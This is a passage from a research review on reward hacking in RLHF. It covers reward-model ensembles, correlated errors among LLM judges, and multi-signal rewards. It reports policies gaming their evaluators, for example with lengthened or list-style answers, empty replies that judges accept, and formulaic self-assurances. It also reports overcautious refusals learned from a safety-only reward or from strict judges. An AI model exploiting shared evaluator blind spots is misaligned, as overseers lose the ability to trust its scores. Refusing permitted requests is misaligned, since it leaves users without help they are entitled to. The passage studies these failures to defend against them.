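Merging the scores required a correction because preference data only determine the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores for that prompt fits the data equally well. If one member scores the answers to a prompt between 0 and 1 and another scores them between 10 and 11, the minimum always comes from the first member. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a term to the training objective that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

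The 25 models performed almost identically on ordinary test data. The largest summarization models agreed with human preferences 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points between models. The models differed more when they were used to select outputs. When one of them picked the best of 64 summaries, its own scores implied an improvement of 2.2 points over an average summary. The improvement was 2.0 points when scored by models that shared its pretraining, and 1.7 when scored by models with different pretraining. About a quarter of the apparent gain therefore did not carry over to models with a different pretraining seed. Reinforcement learning made the models disagree more, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

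Eisenstein and colleagues estimated true quality with two held-out evaluators. One was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same data as the ensembles, and the other was PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on that data. PaLM 2 compared each new answer with one from the original policy, in both orders, so that a bias toward the first answer would not distort the result.

The table gives results for Reddit summaries with best-of-64 sampling and the mean as the aggregation rule. Each figure is the share of prompts on which the larger T5 model rated the selected summary higher than one from the original policy.

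| Reward signal | 220 million parameters | 770 million | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 68.5% | 79.2% | 85.3% |
| Five models, different fine-tuning | 70.0% | 81.4% | 87.3% |
| Five models, different pretraining | 72.1% | 85.0% | 90.0% |

At the largest size, different pretraining helped by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for different fine-tuning. The choice of aggregation rule made less difference. Across the four rules tested, the pretraining ensemble's win rate ranged from 88.3% with the minimum to 90.0% with the mean.

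A developer could also use the same resources to train one larger reward model. An ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models, with 3.85 billion parameters in total, reached 85.0%, no better than the 85.3% for a single 3-billion-parameter model. On the assistant task, the ensemble did better, with 79.2% against 77.9%. In these experiments, an ensemble performed about as well as a single model of similar total size.

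Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point, and here the pretraining ensembles did delay overoptimization. With 770-million-parameter models on the Reddit task, Eisenstein and colleagues weakened the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01, which allows stronger optimization of the reward. The larger T5 model's score fell from 1.51 to 1.43 for policies trained with single models and from 1.66 to 1.56 for those trained with fine-tuning ensembles, but rose from 1.85 to 2.04 for those trained with pretraining ensembles. With the smallest reward models, the same change lowered the score in every case. The score fell less for pretraining ensembles (from −0.34 to −0.82) than for single models (from −0.46 to −1.78), but the weakest reward models remained exploitable even with different pretraining.

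The ensembles also beat single models when PaLM 2 was the evaluator, but win rates declined as the policies moved further from their starting point, revealing more reward hacking than the T5 evaluator had. An evaluator trained on the same preferences as the reward models can share their errors and overrate a hacked policy.

### Hacks that ensembles did not prevent

Eisenstein and colleagues then examined the trained policies' answers. They found five changes that made them very different from anything in the preference data, and the ensembles prevented none of these changes.

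On the assistant task, the policy began to answer in lists. About 8% of the answers in the preference data had this format, and it was no more common among the answers people preferred than among those they rejected. After training with a pretraining ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Three of the ensemble's five members produced the same effect when used alone, but the other two did not. Averaging the members' scores allows lists to spread anyway, because high scores from some members can outweigh neutral scores from the rest.

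On the Reddit task, summaries doubled in length and copied passages about twice as long from the original post. The summaries people preferred in the preference data were only slightly longer and copied slightly more, but training greatly exaggerated these differences. News summaries instead became shorter and dropped numbers. A short, vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong, so every reward model for factual accuracy scored it higher. Eisenstein and colleagues suggested that this easy strategy explains why ensembles brought only small gains on the news task.

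Of the policies trained with the mean of five 770-million-parameter reward models, the one whose Reddit summaries doubled in length received the highest score from the larger T5 model, so a developer who relied on that score would have chosen the hacked policy.

Their explanation is that disagreement between ensemble members is a useful warning when an answer is hard to classify, because small differences between members then change the verdict. It is less useful for answers far from the training data, where the members may all err in the same direction, as in extremal Goodhart. Afrin and Shihab later proved a more general version of this limit. If all the evaluators share some error, their scores are exactly what they would be if the answer really were that much better, so no calculation on the scores alone can detect the error, and an uncertainty penalty cannot protect against it.

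### Why the two studies disagree

Coste and colleagues concluded that cautious aggregation "practically eliminates overoptimization", but Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. The two groups measured partly different things. Coste and colleagues mostly checked whether the gold score fell. A policy can develop a tendency that people would dislike without its gold score falling, as the long Reddit summaries show.

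The source of the labels also favoured the ensembles in the earlier study. The same gold model labelled the training data and judged the results, so any of its biases counted as correct. If it preferred long answers, a reward model that learned to reward length was accurate by definition. Reward models trained on human preferences can also learn superficial habits, but these can count as errors when a separate model such as PaLM 2 judges the results.

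Random label noise probably helped too. Randomly flipped labels follow no pattern, so they cannot make every member score lists higher. They mainly add error that differs between members, which averaging reduces. The measurements of Coste and colleagues fit this explanation. With noisy labels, the members disagreed much more and the gain from the ensemble was more than twice as large. Real annotators also make systematic mistakes, which can become errors that the members share.

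Ensembles can fail even with synthetic labels. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also used a gold model, but trained a policy with 7 billion parameters, five times the size of Coste and colleagues' policy. Dai and colleagues tested ensembles of four reward models at each of three sizes, up to 2.7 billion parameters, combining their scores with the minimum rule and with the uncertainty-penalized rule. The policies still overoptimized. One possible reason is that they tested the KL penalty as a separate method, while Coste and colleagues had needed a small KL penalty alongside the cautious rules to stop the decline.

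Dai and colleagues attributed the failure to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. They sorted the policy's answers by whether every word was plausible in context, given that data. A reward model agreed with the gold model in 75.9% of comparisons when the answers contained only plausible words, and in 58.1% when they contained at least one implausible word. Answers with implausible words became more common as training went on. Their method, which penalizes such words directly, kept the gold score rising where the ensembles failed. They designed the comparison to promote that method, so it may not show ensembles at their best, but the drop in accuracy helps explain how all four members could fail together.

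### Cheaper ensembles and what they give up

Pretraining a language model five times is far too expensive for most developers, and even a fine-tuning ensemble has to run every member on every answer. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, measured the extra time this takes for a reward model with 1.1 billion parameters. An ensemble of four took about four hours to train, compared with one hour for a single model, and it took about four times as long to score a batch of answers.

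WARM, a method from 2024, averages the parameters of several reward models instead of their scores. This produces a single model of ordinary size, which avoids the extra computation of running several. Averaging generally works only if the models started from the same pretrained model, because the same parameter can have unrelated functions in two networks that were pretrained separately. WARM therefore usually can't combine models with different pretraining, the kind of diversity that helped most in the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues. It also produces only one score, so a developer can't take the minimum of several scores or penalize disagreement between them.

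Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the pretrained model fixed and trains only a small set of added parameters for each member, so each extra member takes little storage but still produces its own score. Another version uses even fewer resources by giving all the members one shared network and training only a separate final scoring layer for each. These members can differ only in how they weight the same internal features. Fu and Xue cite an earlier comparison in which LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of final layers, as one would expect if ensembles work better when their members can differ more. But LoRA members still share a pretrained model, and Eisenstein and colleagues noted that work on LoRA ensembles and weight averaging had covered only fine-tuning ensembles.

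Fu and Xue's own method creates the diversity within one model. They made eight copies, called "experts", of certain layers of a language model. One expert processes every word, and a routing component chooses some of the other seven for each word. After training the model on preferences, they merged the eight experts into one by a weighted average. Training took about twice as long as for an ordinary reward model, but the merged model ran just as fast.

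In PPO training, the better versions of the merged model generally reached higher gold scores than WARM or an ensemble of four. The finished policies differed only slightly. In comparisons judged by GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, the best version beat the policy trained on the ensemble mean on 22.0% of prompts, lost on 17.6%, and tied on the rest. Another version won on 11.8% and lost on 17.1%. The gold scores of the merged models also fell after their peak, so some reward hacking remained.

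The reward models in this study were weak. The best merged version picked the preferred answer in only 58% to 61% of pairs on three standard tests, where guessing gets 50%. The gold model was also trained on the same preference data, so it could have missed any flaw that every model learned from those data. The study gives good evidence that merging saves computing time, but much weaker evidence that it adds protection against reward hacking.

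### An audit of 31 panels

Comparing one reward model with one ensemble can mislead, because the ensemble may contain a better model. Afrin and Shihab avoided this problem by testing all 31 possible panels of five evaluators, from each evaluator alone to all five together. A language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 candidate answers to each of 320 grade-school mathematics problems. Every panel scored the same answers. An answer's true quality was 1 if an exact check showed that its final answer was correct and 0 if not. Afrin and Shihab used 200 of the problems to fit and calibrate the methods and the other 120 for the final results.

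The full panel inflated the chosen answer's score by 0.107 less than the average single evaluator did, on the audit's scale (95% interval 0.080 to 0.139). Quality improved by only 0.028 (95% interval 0.003 to 0.058), or about three more correct answers per hundred problems, and the data are also compatible with almost no gain.

They then compared six ways of using the five evaluators with 32 candidates per problem: the mean, the minimum, an uncertainty penalty, the best single evaluator, a weighting based on how the evaluators' errors varied together, and CARE, a statistical method that tries to estimate shared influences on the scores. No rule was reliably better than the mean at choosing correct answers. On the 120 test problems, the mean chose 12 correct answers, the best single evaluator 9 and CARE 11, while the other three rules chose 13 each. A difference of one answer is weak evidence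 that one rule is better. The rules differed more in score inflation. Every alternative except the weighted rule inflated scores more than the mean did, and the best single evaluator was clearly worse than the mean.

The small number of correct answers limits what this audit can show. The generator solved only about 3% of the problems on a typical attempt, and only 44 of the 120 test problems had any correct candidate. Even the best rules missed most of those 44. A stronger generator would give the evaluators more correct answers but could also produce more convincing wrong ones. The audit covers a single task and selection among at most 32 fixed candidates, so it cannot show what happens when a policy learns from the panel's scores.

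An earlier audit by Afrin and Shihab used two small generators and a wider mix of evaluators, including reward models built on the Gemma and Mistral families of language models. A panel of four had an effective number of about 1.5, corresponding to an average error correlation of roughly 0.56. This estimate may be too pessimistic because they measured errors against another learned evaluator. When that evaluator scores an answer too low, every panel member appears to have overrated it, so the evaluator's mistake looks like an error shared by the panel. The mathematics audit does not have this problem because a program can check the answers exactly.

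### Training against judges from different developers

A panel can also consist of general language models acting as judges, and developers can choose ones with different training data and designs. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, used such a panel to train a model with 4 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics without using the correct answers. The reward was based on the probability a judge assigned to "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. When the model judged its own work, its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write formulaic reasoning full of empty assurances that its answer must be correct.

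They then added three fixed judges from other developers and averaged the logarithms of the four probabilities, so that one low probability reduces the reward more than it would in an ordinary average. If three judges give a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives 0.01, the ordinary mean is 0.68, but averaging the logarithms is equivalent to a probability of 0.29. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because the model again found reasoning templates that most of the judges accepted. One of the four judges was the model in training itself, so the panel was less independent than it could have been. Showing the judges the correct answer for just 1% of the problems largely prevented the collapse, which adding more similar judges had not been shown to do.

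Shared errors can also make judges reject good answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or admit they did not know. A model earned 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected, and 0.5 for "I don't know". At normal settings, the judges accepted too many wrong answers for the models to learn when to abstain, so Yue and Vance made each judge strict enough to accept only 35% of the original model's answers.

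The strict judges rejected many correct answers about the capitals of states that no longer exist, such as Yugoslavia. After training, one model (Llama-3.1-8B) refused to answer 89% to 98% of unseen questions about former capitals it had known, depending on the judge, even though the 750 training questions included only 12 of this type that it answered correctly. It still answered nearly all questions about present-day capitals. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it answered about 95% of the refused questions correctly, so it had not forgotten the former capitals.

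Four of the judges came from four different laboratories, yet their mistakes overlapped heavily. When one of them rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. Yue and Vance then replaced the single judge with a majority vote of five, set to the same strictness. The vote rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct training answers, and the two models then refused to answer for 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known.

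## Why evaluators make the same mistakes

The four judges that kept rejecting the same correct answers about former capitals came from four different laboratories. Such shared mistakes are common, and several large studies have measured how much they overlap by giving many language models the same questions and comparing their errors.

### How often models fail together

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their majority label counted as correct. The judges' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs (5.1%), and on 29 of those they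 all gave the same wrong label. Independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on less than one pair.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single judge (71.8%). Kohli estimated that a panel of independent judges would have reached about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. On a test closer to a reward model's job, choosing the better of two answers, the effective number was 1.99. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation of their errors from 0.391 to 0.456.

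Some of these shared errors may reflect disputed labels rather than mistakes, because the annotators disagreed about many pairs. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the effective number was still only 2.67.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models pick the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. Among 71 models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, they did so 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% at random.

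More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. On HELM, an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy went with about 5.5 points more agreement, while coming from the same company added 2.2. On Hugging Face, the company mattered more (6.6 points) and accuracy mattered less (about 1.4). Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. This inflated the scores of weaker models, because the key marked a wrong answer as right whenever both models made the same mistake. A policy trained against a judge like this would earn reward for copying the judge's errors.

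Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for the fact that accurate models agree often just by being right. Their measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would show. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its band. Similarity rose with accuracy. They also had nine judges grade free-text answers from 39 models without access to the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. For example, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate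 on the multiple-choice versions (51% against 41%).

These studies compare models two at a time, but an exploit must fool every evaluator at once to defeat a minimum rule. Pairwise figures cannot show how often that happens. In the invented example below, three evaluators judge four equally common items.

| Item | Who errs in group A | Who errs in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only evaluator 1 | Nobody |
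| 2 | Only evaluator 2 | Evaluators 1 and 2 |
| 3 | Only evaluator 3 | Evaluators 1 and 3 |
| 4 | All three | Evaluators 2 and 3 |

In both groups, each evaluator errs on two of the four items and each pair errs together on one, so the errors of any two evaluators are uncorrelated. But all three evaluators in group A err together on one item, which never happens in group B.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 language models from 21 providers, including several released in 2026, all fail on the same question. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics questions, or 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). Statistical models fitted to the pairwise correlations between their errors predicted only 2.1% to 2.3%. These predictions were accurate for pairs of language models but grew steadily worse as Chen added more.

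Chen's explanation is that all models fail on the same few questions. If these questions make up a share π of the total, and each model fails independently with probability α on each of the rest, then m models all fail on a share π + (1 − π)αᵐ. With π = 0.05 and α = 0.2, going from 3 models to 67 lowers this share only from 5.8% to 5.0%.

Multiple-choice tests can hide shared mistakes, because with enough models at least one usually picks the right option. When Chen gave the models 79 graduate-level science questions as multiple choice, at least one model got each question right. When the models had to write their own answers to the same questions, all of them failed on 10. This doesn't show that the same wrong answer would fool all of them, since they may have given different wrong answers.

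### Where the shared errors come from

Reward models can inherit an error from pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma. The researchers scored single words as answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about freedom and achievement, and the Gemma-based models to words about love and relationships. The same difference already appeared in the pretrained models' word probabilities. It persisted when the researchers built their own reward models from Llama and Gemma and trained them on identical preference data.

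An ensemble built entirely on Llama would therefore keep the Llama preference no matter how many members it had. Adding Gemma-based members would partly offset it, but comparing the two families cannot reveal a bias that both learned from similar text.

Models with different pretraining can learn the same error from shared preference data, which is probably why all of Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles favoured long summaries.

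Collecting preferences from new people helps only if they make different mistakes. Goel and colleagues note that human annotators sometimes share two known biases of AI judges, towards wordy answers and towards options in certain positions. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators had an effective number between 4.0 and 5.8, depending on the dataset, so people's errors overlapped less than the models' did. But that comparison favours people because their own majority defined the correct label, so a mistake that most of them made counted as correct.

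Developers also train evaluators on the outputs of other models. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge trained on 160,000 verdicts from a larger Qwen model. Such a judge can learn the larger model's mistakes along with its standards, and a panel containing both would then count those mistakes twice. This judge did not learn all of them. On one set of questions, the larger model accepted answers with no content 51% of the time on average, while the judge accepted almost none.

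Some links between models are not public. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no announced connection between the two. A developer who picks evaluators from different companies could end up with two near-copies without realising it.

Even unrelated evaluators make the same mistake when they all see the same incomplete evidence. Suppose a coding agent reports that it has fixed a bug and tested the fix. If the evaluators read only the report, each must give the same score to a true report and a false one with identical wording. Different pretraining cannot help, because the text doesn't show which report is true. An evaluator that runs the program can check whether the bug is fixed. The cleaning robot's two cameras have the same limitation, since neither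 can see under the rug.

Finally, parts of the task may be hard for everyone. Knight and Leveson suspected this of the missile-defence program that they had students write separately. About half of the 45 faults they found involved two or more versions. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had given them the most trouble. Students at different universities still made the same mistakes, since every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities.

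*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes part of the overlap to ambiguities in the specification that programmers resolved in the same way. But Knight and Leveson themselves thought that none of the common faults came from the specification, whose ambiguities an earlier experiment had already exposed. They suggested that compilers and ordinary testing might catch the one-off faults and leave the common ones. Reward models could have the same problem if developers mainly correct the errors on which their evaluators disagree.

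Some supporters of multi-version programming criticized the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing them of describing it inaccurately. The newer experiment by Ron and colleagues supports the original finding, and the overlap appeared even between programs written by different coding agents or in different programming languages.

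### From test questions to training

All of these figures describe errors on fixed items, whereas training can search out errors that an ordinary test would never include.

Zhao and colleagues found such an error during a training run. A language model judge compared each of the policy's answers with the correct one and rewarded a match. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) and eventually consisted of generic opening phrases with no solution, but the judge kept accepting them.

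Zhao and colleagues then tried ten such empty answers, including single punctuation marks, on judges from several developers. Many judges accepted them, but at very different rates. On one set of general questions, the average acceptance rate was below 1% for Anthropic's Claude 4 and OpenAI's o1, 10% for GPT-4o and 66% for a large Llama 3 model. Taking the minimum score from a panel would block nearly all of these answers if one judge were resistant, whereas a majority vote would let many through if most judges were susceptible. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. The more lasting lesson is that researchers learned of the weakness from a policy that had exploited it.

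### Why agreement does not prove correctness

When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% when they disagreed. Agreement was informative on these test items, but much less than it would have been with independent judges. Unanimous verdicts from independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time, instead of 9.1%.

Training can remove most of the information that remains in the evaluators' agreement. Suppose a policy writes 500 good answers and 500 bad ones, and the evaluators unanimously approve 400 of the good answers and 5 bad ones that exploit a shared flaw. Unanimous approval is then correct in 400 of 405 cases, or 99%. If the policy learns to exploit the flaw in all 500 bad answers, that falls to 400 of 900, or 44%, even though the evaluators haven't changed.

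Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone cannot reveal such a shared error, because any set of scores fits two different worlds. In the invented example below, three evaluators score two answers.

| Answer | Scores | Quality in world 1 | Shared error in world 1 | Quality in world 2 | Shared error in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.1, 7.9, 8.0 | 8 | 0 | 6 | +2 |
| B | 6.2, 5.8, 6.0 | 6 | 0 | 8 | −2 |

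In world 1, the evaluators have no shared error and A is the better answer. In world 2, B is the better answer, but the evaluators all overrate A and underrate B. Their private errors and all their scores are the same in both worlds.

In the earlier error model, sⱼ = q + c + uⱼ, the scores alone cannot separate the quality q from the shared error c. Adding any zero-mean function h of the answers to q and subtracting it from c leaves every score unchanged, along with every statistic that depends only on the scores, including their mean, minimum and amount of disagreement. Collecting more scores from the same evaluators therefore does not help. Methods such as CARE separate the two by assuming a particular structure for quality and for the shared influences, so their conclusions depend on that assumption.

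Low disagreement can even be a bad sign. Among panels whose members are equally accurate, those that disagree less on average are less reliable. Suppose that each of J evaluators has an error with variance σ², that any two errors have correlation ρ, and that no evaluator is consistently more generous than the others on a given prompt. The expected disagreement, measured as the variance of the scores around their mean, is σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J. This disagreement and the variance of the mean error always add up to σ². With σ = 1, four evaluators with uncorrelated errors have an expected disagreement of 0.75 and a mean error with variance 0.25. At a correlation of 0.65, the disagreement falls to 0.26 and the variance of the mean error rises to 0.74.

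Detecting shared error therefore requires an outside check, such as an exact answer checker, a measured outcome or a trusted expert. If the check is noisy, its mistakes look like shared error. Suppose four evaluators have unrelated errors with variance 1, and the check has an independent error with variance 1. The evaluators' apparent errors then have a correlation of 0.5, and their effective number appears to be 1.6 instead of 4. Studies of joint failure can have the same problem, because a mistake in the answer key makes every model that answers correctly look wrong. The answer key could be wrong for a few of the 17 questions that all of Chen's models failed.

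To fix this, Afrin and Shihab use two outside checks whose errors are unrelated. Subtracting each check from the evaluators' scores gives two estimates of every evaluator error. Because the checks' own errors are unrelated, they don't contribute to the covariance between the two sets of estimates. In a simulation, this method recovered the true variance of the combined error, 0.625, to within 0.002.

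Suitable checks are harder to find in practice. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out evaluators from different model families. The evaluators' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to prefer opposite answers. Afrin and Shihab also tried to turn the two-check method into a guarantee for a real mathematics task. With 80 pairs of answers, the guarantee was too loose to be useful, and they estimated that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs.

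### What has reduced shared error

Choosing evaluators from different model families has helped less than one might expect. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation between judges from the same family was only 0.047 higher than between judges from different families. The three most correlated pairs all matched judges from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.603, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the most accurate judge from each family lowered the effective number of judges to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. Separate pretraining helped the ensembles of Eisenstein and colleagues, but it did not remove the errors that every member had learned.

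Chen found a small benefit from mixing models of similar accuracy. Three different models had less correlated errors than three samples from the best model (0.42 against 0.80), and their combined answers were 2.7 percentage points more accurate on average. On the competition mathematics questions, the gain was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance. Mixing models of unequal quality reduced accuracy. On a hard benchmark, majority votes among three such models were on average 10 points less accurate than the best of the three. These experiments combined answers to fixed questions, so they offer only indirect evidence about how rewards behave during training.

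Better formulas for combining the votes have not solved the problem either. Kohli tried weighting the judges by accuracy and estimating each judge's typical errors. The reliable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even when they could use the correct labels to set the weights.

Correcting a flaw works much better, but somebody has to find it first. Zhao and colleagues cut 20,000 model-written solutions down to their first sentence, labelled them as wrong, and added them to the judges' training data. The retrained judges accepted almost none of the empty answers, including kinds absent from the training data, and still agreed closely with human verdicts on ordinary answers. Knight and Leveson recommended a similar approach for software. They pointed out that hardware engineers look for ways redundant parts could fail together and change the designs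 accordingly, instead of relying on chance differences.

Pairing an exact checker with a learned judge is promising because the two work differently. A program that compares final answers is unaffected by confident wording. It typically errs by accepting a lucky guess, which a judge that reads the reasoning might catch. Afrin and Shihab consider such a pair the most credible choice for their two outside checks, though they validated the method only in simulation.

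Evidence from training is limited. Rentschler and Roberts found a benefit from giving judges a few correct answers, but the result comes from one small model and grade-school mathematics. In Zhao and colleagues' failed run, the judge had the correct answer to every question and still accepted empty replies, which a program checking for a matching final answer would have rejected.

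## Adding a second signal of a different kind

Every evaluator in the ensembles and panels above scored the same thing, usually correctness or overall quality. The 2016 proposal also covered different proxies for one informal goal, such as the cleaning robot's camera count and the weight of dirt in its bin. Signals like these can make up for each other's flaws only if a behaviour that exploits one scores badly on another.

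### What an exploit costs on the other signal

Suppose a student asks a chatbot how detectives solved a famous poisoning. One signal scores how safe the answer is, and another scores how helpful it seems. The scores below are invented and out of 10.

| Behaviour | Safety | Helpfulness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the case accurately | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| Refuses to answer | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Tells a harmless, made-up story | 9 | 8 | 17 |

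If safety is the only signal, refusing earns the most. Adding helpfulness fixes this, because a refusal gains 2 points of safety but loses 6 points of helpfulness compared with the accurate answer. The made-up story still earns more than the accurate answer, because it scores higher on both signals.

More generally, suppose an exploit scores g points more than honest behaviour on the first signal and c points less on the second. If the second signal has weight w in the sum, the exploit's net advantage is

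g − wc.

The second signal removes the incentive only if wc is larger than g. For the refusal, any weight above 1/3 is enough. If an exploit has no effect on the second signal, c is zero and no weight helps. The made-up story has a c of −1, so giving helpfulness more weight makes the story more attractive.

During training, a policy may also find a version of the exploit that loses less reward on the second signal. The weight on that signal may then be too low to prevent the exploit, even if it was high enough at the start.

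### A safety score that favours refusals

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes an experiment much like the refusal example. The team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. In one version, the model earned a reward of 1 if a safety classifier called Qwen3Guard judged both its reasoning and its answer safe, and 0 otherwise.

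In the other version, the reward was a helpfulness score from a separate model, capped at −5 for refusals and −10 for unsafe answers. An answer with a helpfulness score of 3 would earn 3 if the classifier labeled it safe and −10 if not.

The test set contained 2,000 harmful requests and 210 harmless ones. To judge safety in the test, the team used a much larger Qwen model and a classifier called WildGuard instead of Qwen3Guard. The table shows the results when the model answered without reasoning first.

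| Reward in training | Safe, according to the larger Qwen model | Safe, according to WildGuard | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| Safety only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Helpfulness, with caps for refusals and unsafe answers | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% |

A high refusal rate on this test does not always indicate hacking, because refusing a harmful request is often right. But if the 96.6% applies to the whole test set, the safety-only model must have refused at least 135 of the 210 harmless requests. Results were similar when the model reasoned before answering, with refusal rates of 95.2% for the safety-only reward and 6.2% for the combined one.

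The combined reward made the answers less safe. The share that the larger Qwen model rated not safe rose from 0.3% to 13.5%. The increase was only 1.9 percentage points when measured with WildGuard, but WildGuard had also flagged fewer of the original model's answers. Some of these answers may exploit the new reward by being helpful in harmful ways that Qwen3Guard misses.

The experiment shows that a second source of reward can remove an exploit, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the helpfulness score. The Qwen Team already knew that the model might refuse everything, and the cap on refusals penalized that. The caps also make the reward rule different from a weighted sum, in which a high enough helpfulness score could make up for an unsafe answer.

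### Missing backgrounds and extra limbs

Image generators provide an example of a second signal that covers only some of the exploits. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) trained two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. One of their rewards was GenEval, an automatic check of whether an image contains the objects and arrangement that the prompt describes. When they trained on GenEval alone, the generator often drew the right objects but simplified the background or left it out. GenEval does not reward a background, so leaving it out does not lower the score.

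Liang and colleagues then added HPS, a model that predicts which images people prefer. The generator still drew the right objects and now produced richer scenes. The second reward delayed the shortcuts and made them less severe, but they could still take over with enough training, so the researchers recommended stopping early. They judged the improvement by looking at the images, so its size is uncertain.

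A KL penalty helped less. It slowed the rise in reward, but runs with and without the penalty showed similar hacking once they reached similar rewards. This resembles what Gao and colleagues found for language models.

Part of the delay from adding rewards may also come from slower training. In a separate experiment with three equally weighted rewards (GenEval, HPS and a measure of how well the image matches the text), the newer generator reached a GenEval score of 0.924 after 300 training iterations, compared with 0.976 with GenEval alone. The older generator's score fell from 0.639 to 0.499. Only a third of the prompts in the three-reward runs came from GenEval's own dataset, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

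Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, found an exploit that adding a second signal did not prevent. They trained another image generator, Janus-Pro, with HPS, an object detector, or both. HPS alone led to oversaturated colours, and the detector alone led to plain scenes centred on the requested objects. Using both gave steadier improvements, but under every combination the generator drew structural errors, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

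To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images in which only one image had such errors, and found that the errors barely lowered either score. HPS gave the clean image the higher score in 108 pairs, which is close to chance. The detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, because a bent racket can still be recognizable as a racket.

They then built a third signal to detect this flaw by tuning a vision-language model's instructions on about 200 example images until it could tell images with structural errors from clean ones. This artifact score rated the clean image better in 161 of the 202 pairs. The table shows the trained generators' realism scores on a separate benchmark, where the original generator scored 0.3550.

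| Signals used in training | Realism |
|---|---|
| HPS | 0.4515 |
| HPS and object detector | 0.4805 |
| HPS, object detector and two other models | 0.4945 |
| HPS and artifact score | 0.5760 |
| HPS, object detector and artifact score | 0.5765 |

A pair of signals that included the artifact score did much better than a set of four without it. Once the artifact score was included, adding the object detector hardly changed realism, although it made the images match their prompts better. But adding the artifact score to HPS and the detector lowered the benchmark's aesthetic score from 0.5960 to 0.5210. The artifact score also rated the flawed image higher in 39 of the 202 pairs, so with longer training the model might learn to make errors that the score misses.

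### Rewarding answers that users love

A new signal can also introduce its own exploit. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used data from Meta's chatbot, whose users can mark a message with a heart, called a Love reaction. About 0.1% of messages receive one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these reactions, then used it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

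The predictor looked reliable beforehand. Its average scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in real users' reactions across ten earlier versions of the chatbot that developers had not directly trained for Love reactions.

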